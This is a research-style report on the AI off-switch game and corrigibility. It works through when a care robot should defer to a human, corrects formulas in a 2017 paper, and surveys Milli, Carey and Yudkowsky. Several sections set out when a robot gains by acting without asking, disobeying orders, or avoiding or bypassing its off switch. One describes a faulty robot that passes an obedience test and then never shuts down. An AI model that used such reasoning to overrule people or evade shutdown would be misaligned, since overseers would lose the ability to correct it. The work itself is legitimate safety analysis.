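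Dable-Heath and colleagues explicitly assume that the human plays a fixed strategy, because a real person is unlikely to understand an AI system's model of the world and will simply take the best of the choices she is given. They treat her as part of the environment, with Nature setting her reliability, so only the two robots reason strategically. In one example, the robots are unsure whether they are in a game where each has a best action whatever the other does, or one where each robot's best action depends on the other's, as in rock-paper-scissors. Dable-Heath and colleagues computed the equilibria for different beliefs and levels of human reliability, and found that in some ranges a robot asks the human *more* often as she becomes less reliable. This cannot happen with a single robot, for which a less reliable human is never more worth asking.

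### More than two options

The proof of Proposition 4 works only if there is exactly one wrong option. Suppose the care robot offers the owner three choices: throwing out only the spoiled food (+10), leaving the fridge alone (0) and throwing out everything (−20). She picks the best option 90% of the time and leaves the fridge alone the rest of the time. A player who maximised −u would throw out everything, so a lottery between u and −u never leaves the fridge alone and cannot reproduce her behaviour.

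If we used the lottery anyway, we would value asking at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, when it is worth 9. A robot that could get 8 without asking would then not consult the person, even though it should.

This limitation matters in practice because even modest extensions of the off-switch game have more than two options. In Freedman and Gleave's repeated game, the human can also answer "wait". In the two-robot game, the human effectively picks one of four outcomes if both robots ask. Dable-Heath and colleagues assume that she picks the best outcome with probability r and the worst otherwise. In one of their examples, the four outcomes are worth 3, 4, 1 and 2 to everyone. If the human is right 80% of the time, the expected payoff from asking her is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4. It would be 3.6 if her mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong outcomes. Their assumption therefore makes asking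 look less attractive than it would be with people whose mistakes are usually milder.

The obvious repair is to add more types. For any fixed list of options, we can invent one type for each option, with a utility function that ranks that option highest, and have Nature draw the types with the right probabilities. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) gives the general definition, under which choices are "stochastically rationalizable" if they could come from drawing a type at random and then making that type's deterministic choices. Wängberg and colleagues also claim, more broadly, that a rational player with a different utility function can represent any irrational human. This claim still holds for a fixed list of options, although −u is no longer enough.

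Even this repair can fail if the same distribution of types has to explain the owner's choices from different lists of plans. Suppose she picks plan A over plan B 40% of the time. The robot then adds plan A′, which resembles A but is slightly worse, and she now picks A 60% of the time. No distribution of rational types can explain this increase, because any type that picks A from all three plans must prefer A to B and would also have picked A from the original two. Berbeglia (2018), in *The Generalized Stochastic Preference Choice Model*, calls this pattern the decoy effect and accounts for it by adding some types that are not rational, which Wängberg and colleagues wanted to avoid.

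A distribution of rational types can explain someone's choices if and only if certain sums and differences of their choice probabilities, the Block–Marschak polynomials, are never negative. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (2020) describes Falmagne's proof of this result. With three plans, one of the polynomials is the probability of choosing A from A and B minus the probability of choosing A from all three. In the example this is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the owner's choices violate the condition. A robot that decides which plans to show people could exploit the decoy effect, and no fixed distribution of rational types would describe the people it was influencing.

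### Errors and wishes

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon call the 2017 set-up artificial and find it counterintuitive to model a non-rational human as someone who minimises utility. It would be strange to say that she wants a robot to throw away her insulin, but the model uses −u only to predict which button she will press. A utility function can measure how well things go for a person, and it can also predict what she will choose. For the rational type, u does both. For the anti-rational type, u still measures how well things go for her, and the robot's payoff still depends on it.

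Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon prefer to model a human who sees the value of each option with random noise and picks the one that looks better. With two options, this leads to the same kind of behaviour as a hidden anti-rational type. If the noise on each option follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5.5, the owner of the fridge allows a good clear-out (+10) about 90% of the time and a bad one (−20) about 0.5% of the time. Drawing the anti-rational type with a probability of 10% for the good clear-out and 0.5% for the bad one gives the same results.

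Their version has the advantage of explaining why people err. A little noise can change which option they choose when two have similar value. But it is more restrictive than the hidden type, which can also describe someone who makes more mistakes when the stakes are higher, perhaps because important decisions tend to be complicated. So I don't think the type's strangeness is a reason to reject it in the original game, where the human chooses once between two options.

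The reason is stronger if she can do more than that, such as talk to the robot beforehand. Someone who really wanted to maximise −u would then lie to it about what was in the fridge, whereas someone who occasionally misreads a label would not.

Repeated questions raise another problem, because the modeller must decide whether Nature draws the owner's type once or each time the robot asks. If types are permanent, 10% of owners are always wrong, whereas if Nature draws a new type for each question, every owner is wrong 10% of the time. The robot cannot distinguish these cases from a single answer. But if it later discovers that the owner's first answer was a mistake, then with permanent types it should conclude that she is anti-rational and never defer to her again. With new draws, she is still right nine times out of ten. The 2017 game ends after one answer, so Wängberg and colleagues did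 not have to choose between the two.

### Is the conflict real?

Wängberg and colleagues call the game non-cooperative because the two players can come into conflict over "what is good for H", the human. In the payoff tables, this happens only when she is anti-rational. But if −u represents mistakes, the conflict is an artifact of how the model assigns payoffs. An anti-rational human gets a payoff of 1 when a bad action goes ahead, but no actual person receives that benefit. The robot and the real owner would both prefer the insulin to stay in the fridge.

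The robot and the human can still disagree about who decides. A robot that expects her to answer wrongly may serve her better by not asking, and she may well object. This is a real problem, but it already existed in the 2016 example of the car and the toddler, even though they shared a payoff.

A deeper difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour. Reversing both leaves her behaviour unchanged, because someone who wants the opposite of R and always picks the worst option by her own standards acts exactly like someone who wants R and always picks the best. Even an observer who knew what each would do in every situation could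 not tell them apart.

They argue that preferring the simpler explanation does not settle the matter either, because the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about what she wants or how she errs, and observation alone cannot supply these.

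Suppose the owner refuses to let the robot clear out the fridge. The robot assigns probability 0.07 to her mistakenly refusing a good clear-out and 0.27 to her correctly refusing a bad one. The total probability of a refusal is therefore 0.34, and the robot concludes that hers is a mistake with probability 0.07 ÷ 0.34, or about 21%. A second robot thinks that the clear-out is good with probability 0.3 and that she is right only 10% of the time. It also expects her to refuse with probability 0.34, but it concludes that a refusal is a mistake with probability 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 79%. Because both robots expect the same share of refusals, the share they observe can't show which of them is right, however many such owners they ask.

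## When the robot asks and when it acts

Wängberg and colleagues reduce the robot's average payoff over the four tables to five numbers, and they regard the resulting rule as their main theorem. The rule is nearly right, but the preprint misprints it in two places, and it contains a hidden assumption about when people make mistakes. The thresholds, corrections and counterexamples in this section were derived for this report and are not results from the 2017 paper.

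### The five numbers

| Symbol here | Symbol in the 2017 paper | Meaning | Fridge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | p_u⁺ | Probability that the action is good for the human | 0.7 |
| g | e_u⁺ | Mean gain if it is good | 10 |
| l | −e_u⁻ | Mean size of the loss if it is bad | 20 |
| r_g | p_r⁺ | Probability that she decides correctly if it is good | 0.9 |
| r_b | p_r⁻ | Probability that she decides correctly if it is bad | 0.9 |

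The third row has a minus sign because e_u⁻ in the paper is the average of U_a over the bad cases, which is negative (−20 for the fridge), while l is its size. Wängberg and colleagues also write p_u⁻ for 1 − p, and p_ar⁻ for 1 − r_b, the probability that the human is anti-rational when the action is bad.

The three moves are worth:

- Switch off: 0
- Act: pg − (1 − p)l
- Ask: p·r_g·g − (1 − p)(1 − r_b)l

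If the robot asks, the action goes ahead either when it is good and she allows it, which gives the first term, or when it is bad and she mistakenly allows it, which gives the second. If she stops it, the payoff is 0. For the fridge, the total is 6.3 − 0.6 = 5.7, as before.

The robot doesn't need to know her reliability exactly. If it thinks she is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or always right, asking her once is worth the same as asking someone who is right 90% of the time, because the value of asking rises linearly with r_g and r_b.

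### Only her refusals can favour acting

Asking and acting have the same result if she allows the action, so the choice between them depends entirely on what happens when she refuses. She wrongly stops a good action with probability p(1 − r_g), which costs g on average. She rightly stops a bad one with probability (1 − p)r_b, which saves l on average. Acting therefore beats asking exactly when

p(1 − r_g)g > (1 − p)r_b·l

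The robot acts without asking when the good it would lose to wrongful stops outweighs the harm that rightful stops would prevent. For the fridge, the lost good is 0.7 and the prevented harm is 5.4, so asking is better by 4.7.

The same reasoning works for asking and switching off, which differ only when she would allow the action. Asking is better if

p·r_g·g > (1 − p)(1 − r_b)l

Wängberg and colleagues give a condition only for choosing between acting and asking. The robot must also compare asking with switching itself off, which might be the best option even when asking is better than acting.

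We can combine the two conditions. Let k be the expected good from acting divided by the expected harm, so that k = pg ÷ (1 − p)l. The robot asks when

(1 − r_b) ÷ r_g < k < r_b ÷ (1 − r_g)

The upper limit is the probability that she refuses a bad action divided by the probability that she refuses a good one. If she is right 90% of the time about both, she is nine times as likely to refuse a bad action, so only a robot that expects at least nine times as much good as harm will act without asking her. The lower limit does the same for her approvals, and here it is 1/9. For the fridge, k is 7/6, which is well inside the range. (If she never refuses a good action, there is no upper limit.)

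Such a range exists only if r_g + r_b is more than 1. Someone who approves 95% of proposals regardless of merit has r_g = 0.95 and r_b = 0.05, which add up to exactly 1, so no robot gains by asking her. She is no more useful than the switch that goes off at random, even if 95% of proposals are good and she therefore judges about 90.5% of all proposals correctly.

Under the combined condition, the robot's move depends on three numbers, k, r_g and r_b, although Wängberg and colleagues call all five of their parameters necessary. Doubling every gain and loss leaves k unchanged, so it never changes the robot's choice. It does double Δ, the incentive to ask, so the absolute sizes of the gains and losses matter if each question reduces the payoff.

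### How reliable she has to be

Suppose that she is equally reliable about good and bad actions, so r_g = r_b = r. The robot then asks if

r > max{pg, (1 − p)l} ÷ (pg + (1 − p)l)

When gains and losses are the same size, this simplifies to r > max{p, 1 − p}. The right side is the probability that the robot would be correct if it decided by itself, so the robot asks the human when she is more likely to be right than it is. Wängberg and colleagues introduce the problem in roughly this way, comparing the robot's confidence in its own decision with its confidence in hers. They give millisecond stock trading as an example where a person might decide badly because she can't process the data in time.

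When the stakes are unequal, comparing the two probabilities of being right is no longer enough. In the fridge example, the robot is 70% sure that the clear-out is good, so pg = 7 and (1 − p)l = 6. It asks if r is above 7/13, or about 0.54. It will defer to someone who is right only 60% of the time, even though it would be right 70% of the time if it acted without asking, because a bad clear-out loses twice as much as a good one gains, and her refusals, though unreliable, prevent more than half of the expected harm.

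If the robot is 95% sure, pg = 9.5 and (1 − p)l = 1. The threshold rises to 9.5/10.5, or about 0.905. A human who is right 90% of the time now falls just short:

- Acting is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.50.
- Asking is worth 0.9 × 9.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.45.

The robot therefore goes ahead without giving her a chance to stop it. The table shows the threshold for other values of p.

| Probability that the clear-out is good | Value of acting | Best move if it could not ask | It asks if r is above |
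|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −17 | Switch off | 0.947 |
| 0.30 | −11 | Switch off | 0.824 |
| 0.50 | −5 | Switch off | 0.667 |
| 2/3 | 0 | Either | 0.500 |
| 0.70 | 1 | Act | 0.538 |
| 0.90 | 7 | Act | 0.818 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | Act | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | Act | 0.980 |

The reliability threshold for asking is lowest when acting and switching off look equally good, and it rises as either option becomes more attractive than the other. At p = 0.1, asking someone who is right 90% of the time is worth 0.9 − 1.8 = −0.9, so the robot switches itself off to avoid the risk that she wrongly says yes. With a human this reliable, the robot asks when p is between about 0.18 and 0.947.

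All of this uses the robot's own estimate of p, and the thresholds are just as strict if that estimate is mistaken.

If r_g and r_b can differ, a confident robot may choose to ask a human who catches few mistakes but not one who catches most of them. At p = 0.95, an extra percentage point of r_g adds 0.095 to the value of asking, while an extra point of r_b adds only 0.01. Suppose one human is right 90% of the time about both good and bad clear-outs, while a more lenient one allows every good clear-out but stops only 10% of the bad ones. Asking the lenient human is worth 9.5 − 0.05 × 0.9 × 20 = 8.6, compared with 8.5 for acting, so the robot asks her. It would not ask the first human, even though that human would catch nine times as many bad clear-outs.

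This is correct by the robot's own estimates, because it expects almost every refusal by the first human to block either a good action or a rare bad one, and the wrongful refusals lose slightly more value than the rightful ones save. But a designer who hopes an off switch will catch a robot's unexpected errors probably wants the vigilant supervisor, while the robot has more reason to leave the switch with the lenient one.

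### Two misprints in the preprint

A reader who takes the formulas from the preprint will get different answers. In Theorem 9, Wängberg and colleagues give the value of asking as

p_u⁺ p_r⁺ e_u⁺ + p_r⁻ p_u⁻ e_u⁻

The last term in the theorem should contain p_ar⁻, the probability that the human is wrong about a bad action, instead of p_r⁻, the probability that she is right about it. The correct symbol appears in the proof below the theorem. The commentary that follows has the wrong symbol, but its explanation of the term is correct: it is the loss when a human irrationally lets a bad action go ahead.

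The misprinted formula for the value of asking subtracts exactly the harm that the human would prevent. In the fridge example, if she never makes a mistake, the formula gives asking a value of 7 − 6 = 1, the same as acting, when the true value is 7. If she is right 90% of the time, it gives 6.3 − 5.4 = 0.9 instead of 5.7, so the robot would wrongly decide not to ask.

Corollary 10 contains a different error. According to the corollary, the robot prefers acting to asking exactly when

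p_u⁻ p_r⁻ e_u⁻ − p_u⁺ p_r⁺ e_u⁺ > 0

This can never be true. The first term is zero or negative because e_u⁻ is negative, and the second subtracts a product of nonnegative numbers. Taken literally, the corollary implies that a robot never prefers acting to asking, even when the human is the toddler in the car.

Reading e_u⁻ as the size of the loss doesn't fix the inequality either, because a human who was better at stopping bad actions would then give the robot *more* reason to bypass her.

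What the inequality lacks is the term p_u⁺e_u⁺, the expected gain from acting. The corrected version is

p_u⁺ e_u⁺ − p_u⁺ p_r⁺ e_u⁺ + p_u⁻ p_r⁻ e_u⁻ > 0

which is the condition derived above, p(1 − r_g)g > (1 − p)r_b·l, in the paper's symbols. The missing term appears without explanation in the third line of the corollary's proof. Every step from there on is correct and ends, as it should, with the value of acting minus the value of asking. Both errors are therefore slips in writing out the results, and the argument behind them survives.

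The conference version may contain the same slips. *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter* lists it in the proceedings of AGI-17, the tenth annual conference on artificial general intelligence, and lists no erratum. The preprint is dated June 12, 2017, two days after the deadline for final files given in AGI-17's *Call for Papers*. This suggests that the two texts are close, though their formulas may not be identical. The Australian National University's copy of the published paper is restricted until the end of 2099, so many readers will use the preprint.

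### When mistakes depend on the stakes

The hidden assumption is more serious because correcting the symbols does not remove it. The rule uses one average reliability for all good actions and another for all bad ones. These averages are enough if her reliability does not depend on how much is at stake. Otherwise, the rule can give the wrong value.

Suppose that the clear-out is good but the robot doesn't know how good. It might remove a few stale leftovers, which is worth 1, or food that would have made the owner ill, which is worth 19, and the two are equally likely. She pays little attention to small matters, so she approves the first kind of clear-out with probability 0.5, but she always approves the second. The mean gain is 10 and her average reliability is 0.75, so the formula values asking about a good clear-out at 7.5. The true value is

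0.5 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 19 = 9.75

An owner with the opposite habit always approves the small clear-outs but gets flustered by the important ones and approves only half of them. Asking her is worth 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 19 = 5.25. The formula gives 7.5 again, because the mean gain and her average reliability are the same as before. The robot therefore can't work out what asking is worth from the five statistics alone.

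This can change what the robot does. Suppose the clear-out is good with probability 0.95, a bad one is worth −20, and the owner recognises a bad one 90% of the time. Acting is then worth 8.5. For the first owner, the formula gives asking a value of about 7.0, so the robot would act. The true value of asking is about 9.2, so the robot should ask.

Wängberg and colleagues say that their analysis covers any belief about U_a and any pattern of human error that depends on U_a. Their game does, because Nature can choose the human's type with odds that depend on the exact value of U_a. The problem arises when they merge the branches of the tree and keep only the sign of U_a. In the proof of Theorem 9, they multiply the probability that the action is good and the human is rational by the mean gain over *all* good actions. They should use the mean gain over the good actions that the human judges correctly.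 For the first owner, that mean is 13 instead of 10, because most of the clear-outs she approves are the valuable ones, and the product is 0.75 × 13 = 9.75.

We can repair the rule by weighting her reliability by the stakes. If π(U_a) is the probability that she allows an action worth U_a, we define

r_g = E[π(U_a) × U_a | U_a ≥ 0] ÷ g

r_b = E[(1 − π(U_a)) × |U_a| | U_a < 0] ÷ l

r_g is the share of the possible gain that she allows, and r_b is the share of the possible harm that she stops. For the first owner, r_g is 9.75 ÷ 10 = 0.975, and for the second it is 0.525. With these definitions, the values of the three moves and the conditions for choosing between them are exact. An estimate of r_g from her past decisions is the total gain she allowed divided by the total gain on offer, rather than the share of decisions she got right.

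The weights also deal with actions worth exactly 0, which Wängberg and colleagues count as positive "without loss of generality". This choice matters with plain averages, because her answers to these actions change her average reliability even though the actions don't affect anyone's payoff. Weighted averages exclude them, since their weight is 0.

The original fridge example, in which every good clear-out gains 10 and every bad one loses 20, needs no repair. But the soft-max human in the 2016 paper almost always needs it, because her mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Plain averages give her many errors on trivial matters the same weight as errors on typical ones. They therefore understate how useful she is, and a robot that relied on them would ask too rarely.

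Neth's hotel example, in which booking without asking is worth 40, shows how large the difference can be. If Alice's mistakes follow the soft-max rule with β = 4, she is wrong about 5% of the time.

| | Plain averages | Weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|
| r_g | 0.969 | 0.997 |
| r_b | 0.754 | 0.826 |
| Value of asking | 39.1 | 40.3 |
| Robot's choice | Book without asking | Ask |

A robot using plain averages would stop asking the human once she was wrong more than about 2% of the time, when the correct threshold is 8%.

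The bias is reversed for someone who makes more mistakes when the stakes are higher. Plain averages then overstate how useful she is, and the robot asks too often. So the direction of the error depends on whether the particular person is worse at small decisions or at large ones.

### The same choices as the shared-payoff game

Once we weight reliability by the stakes, it is easy to show that the 2017 rule and the 2016 formula always recommend the same move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues value asking at E[π(U_a) × U_a], the average of the action's worth times the probability that she allows it. We can split this average into the cases where the action is good and the cases where it is bad:

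E[π(U_a) × U_a] = p × E[π(U_a) × U_a | U_a ≥ 0] + (1 − p) × E[π(U_a) × U_a | U_a < 0]

By the definition of r_g, the first average on the right is r_g·g. The second is −(1 − r_b)l, because she lets through whatever share of the harm she does not stop. Substituting these gives

E[π(U_a) × U_a] = p·r_g·g − (1 − p)(1 − r_b)l

which is the value of asking in the 2017 model. Acting is worth E[U_a] = pg − (1 − p)l in both models, and switching off is worth 0 in both. Δ is therefore the same, whatever the robot believes about U_a and however the human's mistakes depend on it.

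The main 2016 results follow from the inequality for acting, p(1 − r_g)g > (1 − p)r_b·l. If the human is rational, r_g = 1 and the left side is zero, so acting is never better than asking. If the robot is certain that the action is good, p = 1 and the right side is zero, so the robot acts unless the human is certain to approve.

It follows that calling the game non-cooperative has no effect on the robot's behaviour.

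The claim that the 2017 analysis is more general also needs a qualification, because the 2016 paper's definition of Δ, which Wängberg and colleagues quote, already applies to any belief and any pattern of errors. They write that the 2016 paper calculated the robot's best action only for bell-curve beliefs and soft-max errors, but this is true only of its plots and its formula containing σ². Their contribution is to break Δ down into quantities that are easier to interpret, and to show that the robot's choice does not depend on the full shape of its beliefs. However, by using plain averages, they discard a feature that does affect the choice, which is whether the human's mistakes fall on the large decisions or the small ones.

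## Disagreement about what is good for the human

A robot that overrules the human serves her well on average if its estimates of the action and of her reliability are right. Wängberg and colleagues see the conflict in the game as a disagreement about what is good for her. This disagreement can arise in several ways, and in some of them the robot's estimates are wrong.

### Three sources of disagreement

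Suppose the care robot wants to clear out the fridge and the owner refuses. There are three possible reasons:

- **She is mistaken.** By her own standards she would be better off with the fridge cleared, but she has misread a label or answered in a hurry.
- **They have different facts.** She knows that her insulin is behind the milk, or the robot has detected that the meat has gone off.
- **The robot is wrong about her values.** It knows what is in the fridge but thinks she would like it empty, when she would rather keep her leftovers.

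The 2017 game represents her mistakes with the anti-rational type. It represents different facts in one direction only, because she always knows what the action is worth to her and the robot does not. (A robot with observations of its own needs a different game.)

The game does not represent a robot that is wrong about the human's values. Wängberg and colleagues call the robot's belief subjective, but they use the same probability p for that belief and for Nature's draw, and have no separate probability for how often such actions are good. Their expected values are therefore the robot's expectations, and the human receives those amounts on average only if the robot's belief is correct.

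The fridge example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 70% of clear-outs are good for the owner but the robot believes 95% are. As before, a good one is worth +10, a bad one −20, and she is right 90% of the time.

| | What the robot expects (p = 0.95) | What she gets on average (p = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 8.50 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 8.45 | 5.7 |

The robot acts without asking because it expects this to gain her 0.05. She actually loses 4.7, which is 94 times as much.

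In general, the robot can lose much more by not asking than it can gain. With this owner, acting is worth 19p − 18 more than asking, where p is the true probability that the clear-out is good. By not asking, the robot gains 1 if the clear-out is certain to be good and loses 18 if it is certain to be bad. A robot that put the probability at 95% would ask her if it thought there was just over a 1% chance that the correct figure was 70%. But a robot with a wrong model may give that possibility no weight.

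The owner can lose as much when the robot misjudges her as when it misjudges the fridge. If the robot correctly believes that p is 0.7 but thinks her answers are no better than a coin toss, it acts, and she again gets 1 instead of 5.7.

### Agreeing to disagree

The robot and the owner might try to settle their disagreement by talking. A theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann gives conditions under which they must agree. An event is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence.

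To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that person 1's probability for the event is q₁ and person 2's is q₂. Consider the set of all situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge. Person 1 assigns the event probability q₁ in every one of these situations, so averaging over everything she might have observed gives the event probability q₁ across the whole set. The same argument for person 2 gives q₂. Under a shared prior, the event has only one probability across that set, so q₁ = q₂.

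Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where both people start by thinking every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, one exchange may not bring them to agreement, because 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. They then have to keep announcing and revising their estimates until the numbers match.

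It isn't enough for each to know the other's number. Suppose there are four equally likely situations and a clear-out is good in situations 1 and 4. The robot learns only whether the situation is one of the first two or one of the last two. The owner learns only whether it is situation 4. If the truth is situation 1, the robot's probability that the clear-out is good is 1/2 and hers is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number. But she can't exclude situation 3, in which the robot would not know whether her number was 1/3 or 1. Their disagreement is therefore not common knowledge, and it can stand. (The four situations are Aumann's, and the fridge is added here.)

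The theorem is about beliefs, but it applies to this dispute over values because the robot has no values of its own in these games. Both players are estimating a fact about the owner, which is whether the clear-out is good for her. If they have the same prior, they can assign that different probabilities only if they have different evidence.

In the 2017 game, the players never reach the point where the theorem would apply. An anti-rational owner refuses a good clear-out because of her payoffs rather than a false belief, so after a refusal the robot still does not know whether her own probability is 0 or 1.

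If the robot and the human told each other their probabilities and still disagreed, at least one of Aumann's conditions would not hold. They might have started from different priors, or one might think that the other reasons badly or is being dishonest. Aumann himself noted that people who respect each other's judgment may still suspect each other of systematic biases like those Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied.

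This restricts the reasons a robot can give for overruling someone. Suppose it tells the owner that it is 95% sure, she replies that she is still against the clear-out, and each knows the other's opinion. The robot cannot justify going ahead just by saying that it has seen more than she has. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, point out that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. If the owner trusted the robot, she would have taken its evidence into account, and it should have done the same with hers. So the robot must think either that she is mistaken, perhaps in not trusting it, or that her prior is worse than its own, and she may think the same about the robot.

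Different priors are the harder case. Harsanyi held that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. If he was right, one of the two has made an error. Otherwise, each can be rational by its own standards, and exchanging evidence is not guaranteed to bring them to agreement. Aumann remarks that reconciling probabilities makes sense as an exchange of information, but not if the differences in priors are "innate".

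There is little reason to expect a robot and a human to share a prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) calls this assumption clearly very strong, because we cannot expect AI systems to start with the same prior as every person they work with on every task. The paper also recounts Scott Aaronson's proof that two agents with a common prior can agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²), however many situations are possible. When ε and δ are both 0.1, 1/(δε²) is 1,000. A robot and a human without a common prior have no such guarantee.

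### A robot that hears the order first

In the off-switch game, a robot that asks the human must accept her answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that can disobey an order after receiving it. In each round, the human orders one of several actions. She knows her own preferences, and the robot's goal is to satisfy them, but it has to infer them from her orders. Her orders follow a soft-max rule like the one in the 2016 game, so she sometimes orders an action other than the one she prefers most.

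Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that obeys every order. They define the *autonomy advantage* as the expected extra payoff from being free to disobey. If the robot's model of her is correct, this advantage is never negative, because the robot can always choose to obey. It is zero in every round only if the robot always does what an obedient robot would do. Always obeying is the best policy if and only if she is rational.

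In the fridge example, the robot starts out 95% sure that the clear-out is good, and the owner is right 90% of the time. After a refusal, the robot still puts the chance that the clear-out is good at about 68%, so going ahead is worth 6.8 − 6.4, or about 0.4. It expects a refusal 14% of the time, so the freedom to disobey is worth about 0.05 per clear-out, the same amount that it expected to gain by not asking in the off-switch game. If the true chance that the clear-out is good is 70%, going ahead after a refusal loses about 13.8 on average. Refusals then come 34% of the time, so the freedom to disobey loses about 4.7 per clear-out. Milli and colleagues call this reversal "rebellion regret".

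Their simulations used ten possible actions, each described by ten features that the human might care about, such as how safe an action is or how long it takes. The robot had to estimate how much weight she gave each feature. It mostly obeyed at first and disobeyed more as it learned, until it followed her orders only when they were the best ones. When the human was less rational, the robot could gain more from disobeying in the long run, but it took longer to learn what she wanted because her orders were noisier evidence.

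Milli and colleagues also compared ways of estimating the weights. The ideal robot starts with a prior and averages over everything the human might want. A simpler robot ignores the prior and uses the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the weights that make her orders so far most probable. The simpler robot follows her first order if any preferences would make that order best, while the ideal robot may reject it because of its prior.

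The simpler robot also behaves the same if it misjudges how error-prone she is. A wrong error rate multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The ideal robot balances her orders against its prior, so a wrong error rate can change what it does. These results assume that her errors follow the soft-max pattern, but Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors do not really follow it.

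### Missing and extra features

In the simulations, the most important mistake a robot's model can make is leaving out something the human cares about. A robot with this mistake disobeys more than it should, and can do worse for her than a robot that always obeys. If the model instead includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more than it would with the correct model. It still does better than a robot that always obeys, and its freedom to disobey eventually becomes as valuable as it would be with the correct model.

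A care robot might model its owner's preferences using a list of features that includes freshness and tidiness but not medicine. The owner keeps her insulin on an untidy shelf of old packets and tells the robot to leave the shelf alone. No weights on freshness and tidiness can explain that order, so the robot concludes that she has made a mistake and throws the insulin out. If its list also included the colour of the packets, it might wrongly conclude that she likes blue ones, but it would leave the shelf alone. Extra features give the robot more ways to explain an order, so it is less inclined to treat the order as a mistake. This is why Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a more complex model.

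A robot can also test its own model. In a test by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a robot that had seen only that order would have followed it. Such a robot should nearly always follow the order, so frequent failures suggest that the model is missing a feature. In that case, the robot testing its model obeys all later orders. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and equally well when none were.

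The robot's response to failing the test matters as much as the test itself. If the overconfident care robot asked about a hundred clear-outs, it would expect about 14 refusals and get about 34. It could correctly conclude that fewer clear-outs are good than it thought. But it could also keep its belief that 95% are good and conclude that the owner is right only 68% of the time, which would explain the refusals equally well and make it more willing to overrule her. Falling back on obedience avoids this mistake because the robot does not have to work out which part of its model is wrong. The care robot that acts without asking never sees the refusals.

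### A programming error that orders cannot correct

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens if the robot's builders make a mistake in its reward function, which scores each outcome given the human's preferences. In his main example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely kinds of preferences the human has. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, in which case the robot values the −50 outcome at +54.

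A faulty robot estimates the value of the risky action as either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever she orders. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action is disastrous, which loses her 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 on average. The other 95% of cases can each gain her at most 2, which adds at most 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 to the average. She therefore expects to lose by using the robot, whatever orders she gives.

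An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't change the outcome, because being off is worth 0 to the faulty robot and carrying on is worth at least 2. More information about the human's preferences doesn't help either. The robot's prior over them is correct, and it may learn from her order exactly which preferences she has, but it will still calculate the wrong payoff from them. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues do not cover this robot, because they assume that what it learns leads it towards the true payoffs. Carey notes that a wrong prior would cause similar problems.

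If the switch works automatically, she can protect herself by ordering the safe action and then ordering a shutdown if the robot heads for the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But this works only if the robot has to pass through a state where she can press the switch. A faulty robot that can avoid that state will do so, and she again faces the expected loss of 2.5.

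Carey tries two repairs to the reward function. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it obey, but a working robot then shuts down too, and the human gets nothing. Utility indifference instead gives the robot exactly the reward it expects to lose by shutting down, so it has no reason to resist once it can be switched off. But small incentives then determine whether it bypasses the switch. It will leave the switch in place if bypassing it would slightly reduce its reward, and will bypass it if reusing the switch's parts would bring a slight benefit.

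He also shows how a robot could pass the test that Milli and colleagues propose and still be dangerous. Suppose the robot records two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, because she always seems to order that action. Once it is free to choose, it performs the bad version every time, so if the good version was "shut down", it will never shut down again.

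Carey wants a small shutdown module with code that people can verify, and it must work even when the rest of the program contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. He thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also moves away from relying on the robot's uncertainty. It specifies a small set of utility functions and shows that they guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game where the robot can send messages.

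### Fully updated deference

Carey's robot contains a bug, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty about human preferences will not keep an advanced AI correctable even if its program does exactly what its designers intended. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains the argument with the example of an AI that considers three goals equally likely to be the right one. When it starts to pursue the first, it sees its programmers reach for the off switch, so it concludes that the first goal is wrong and that each of the other two now has a probability of one half.

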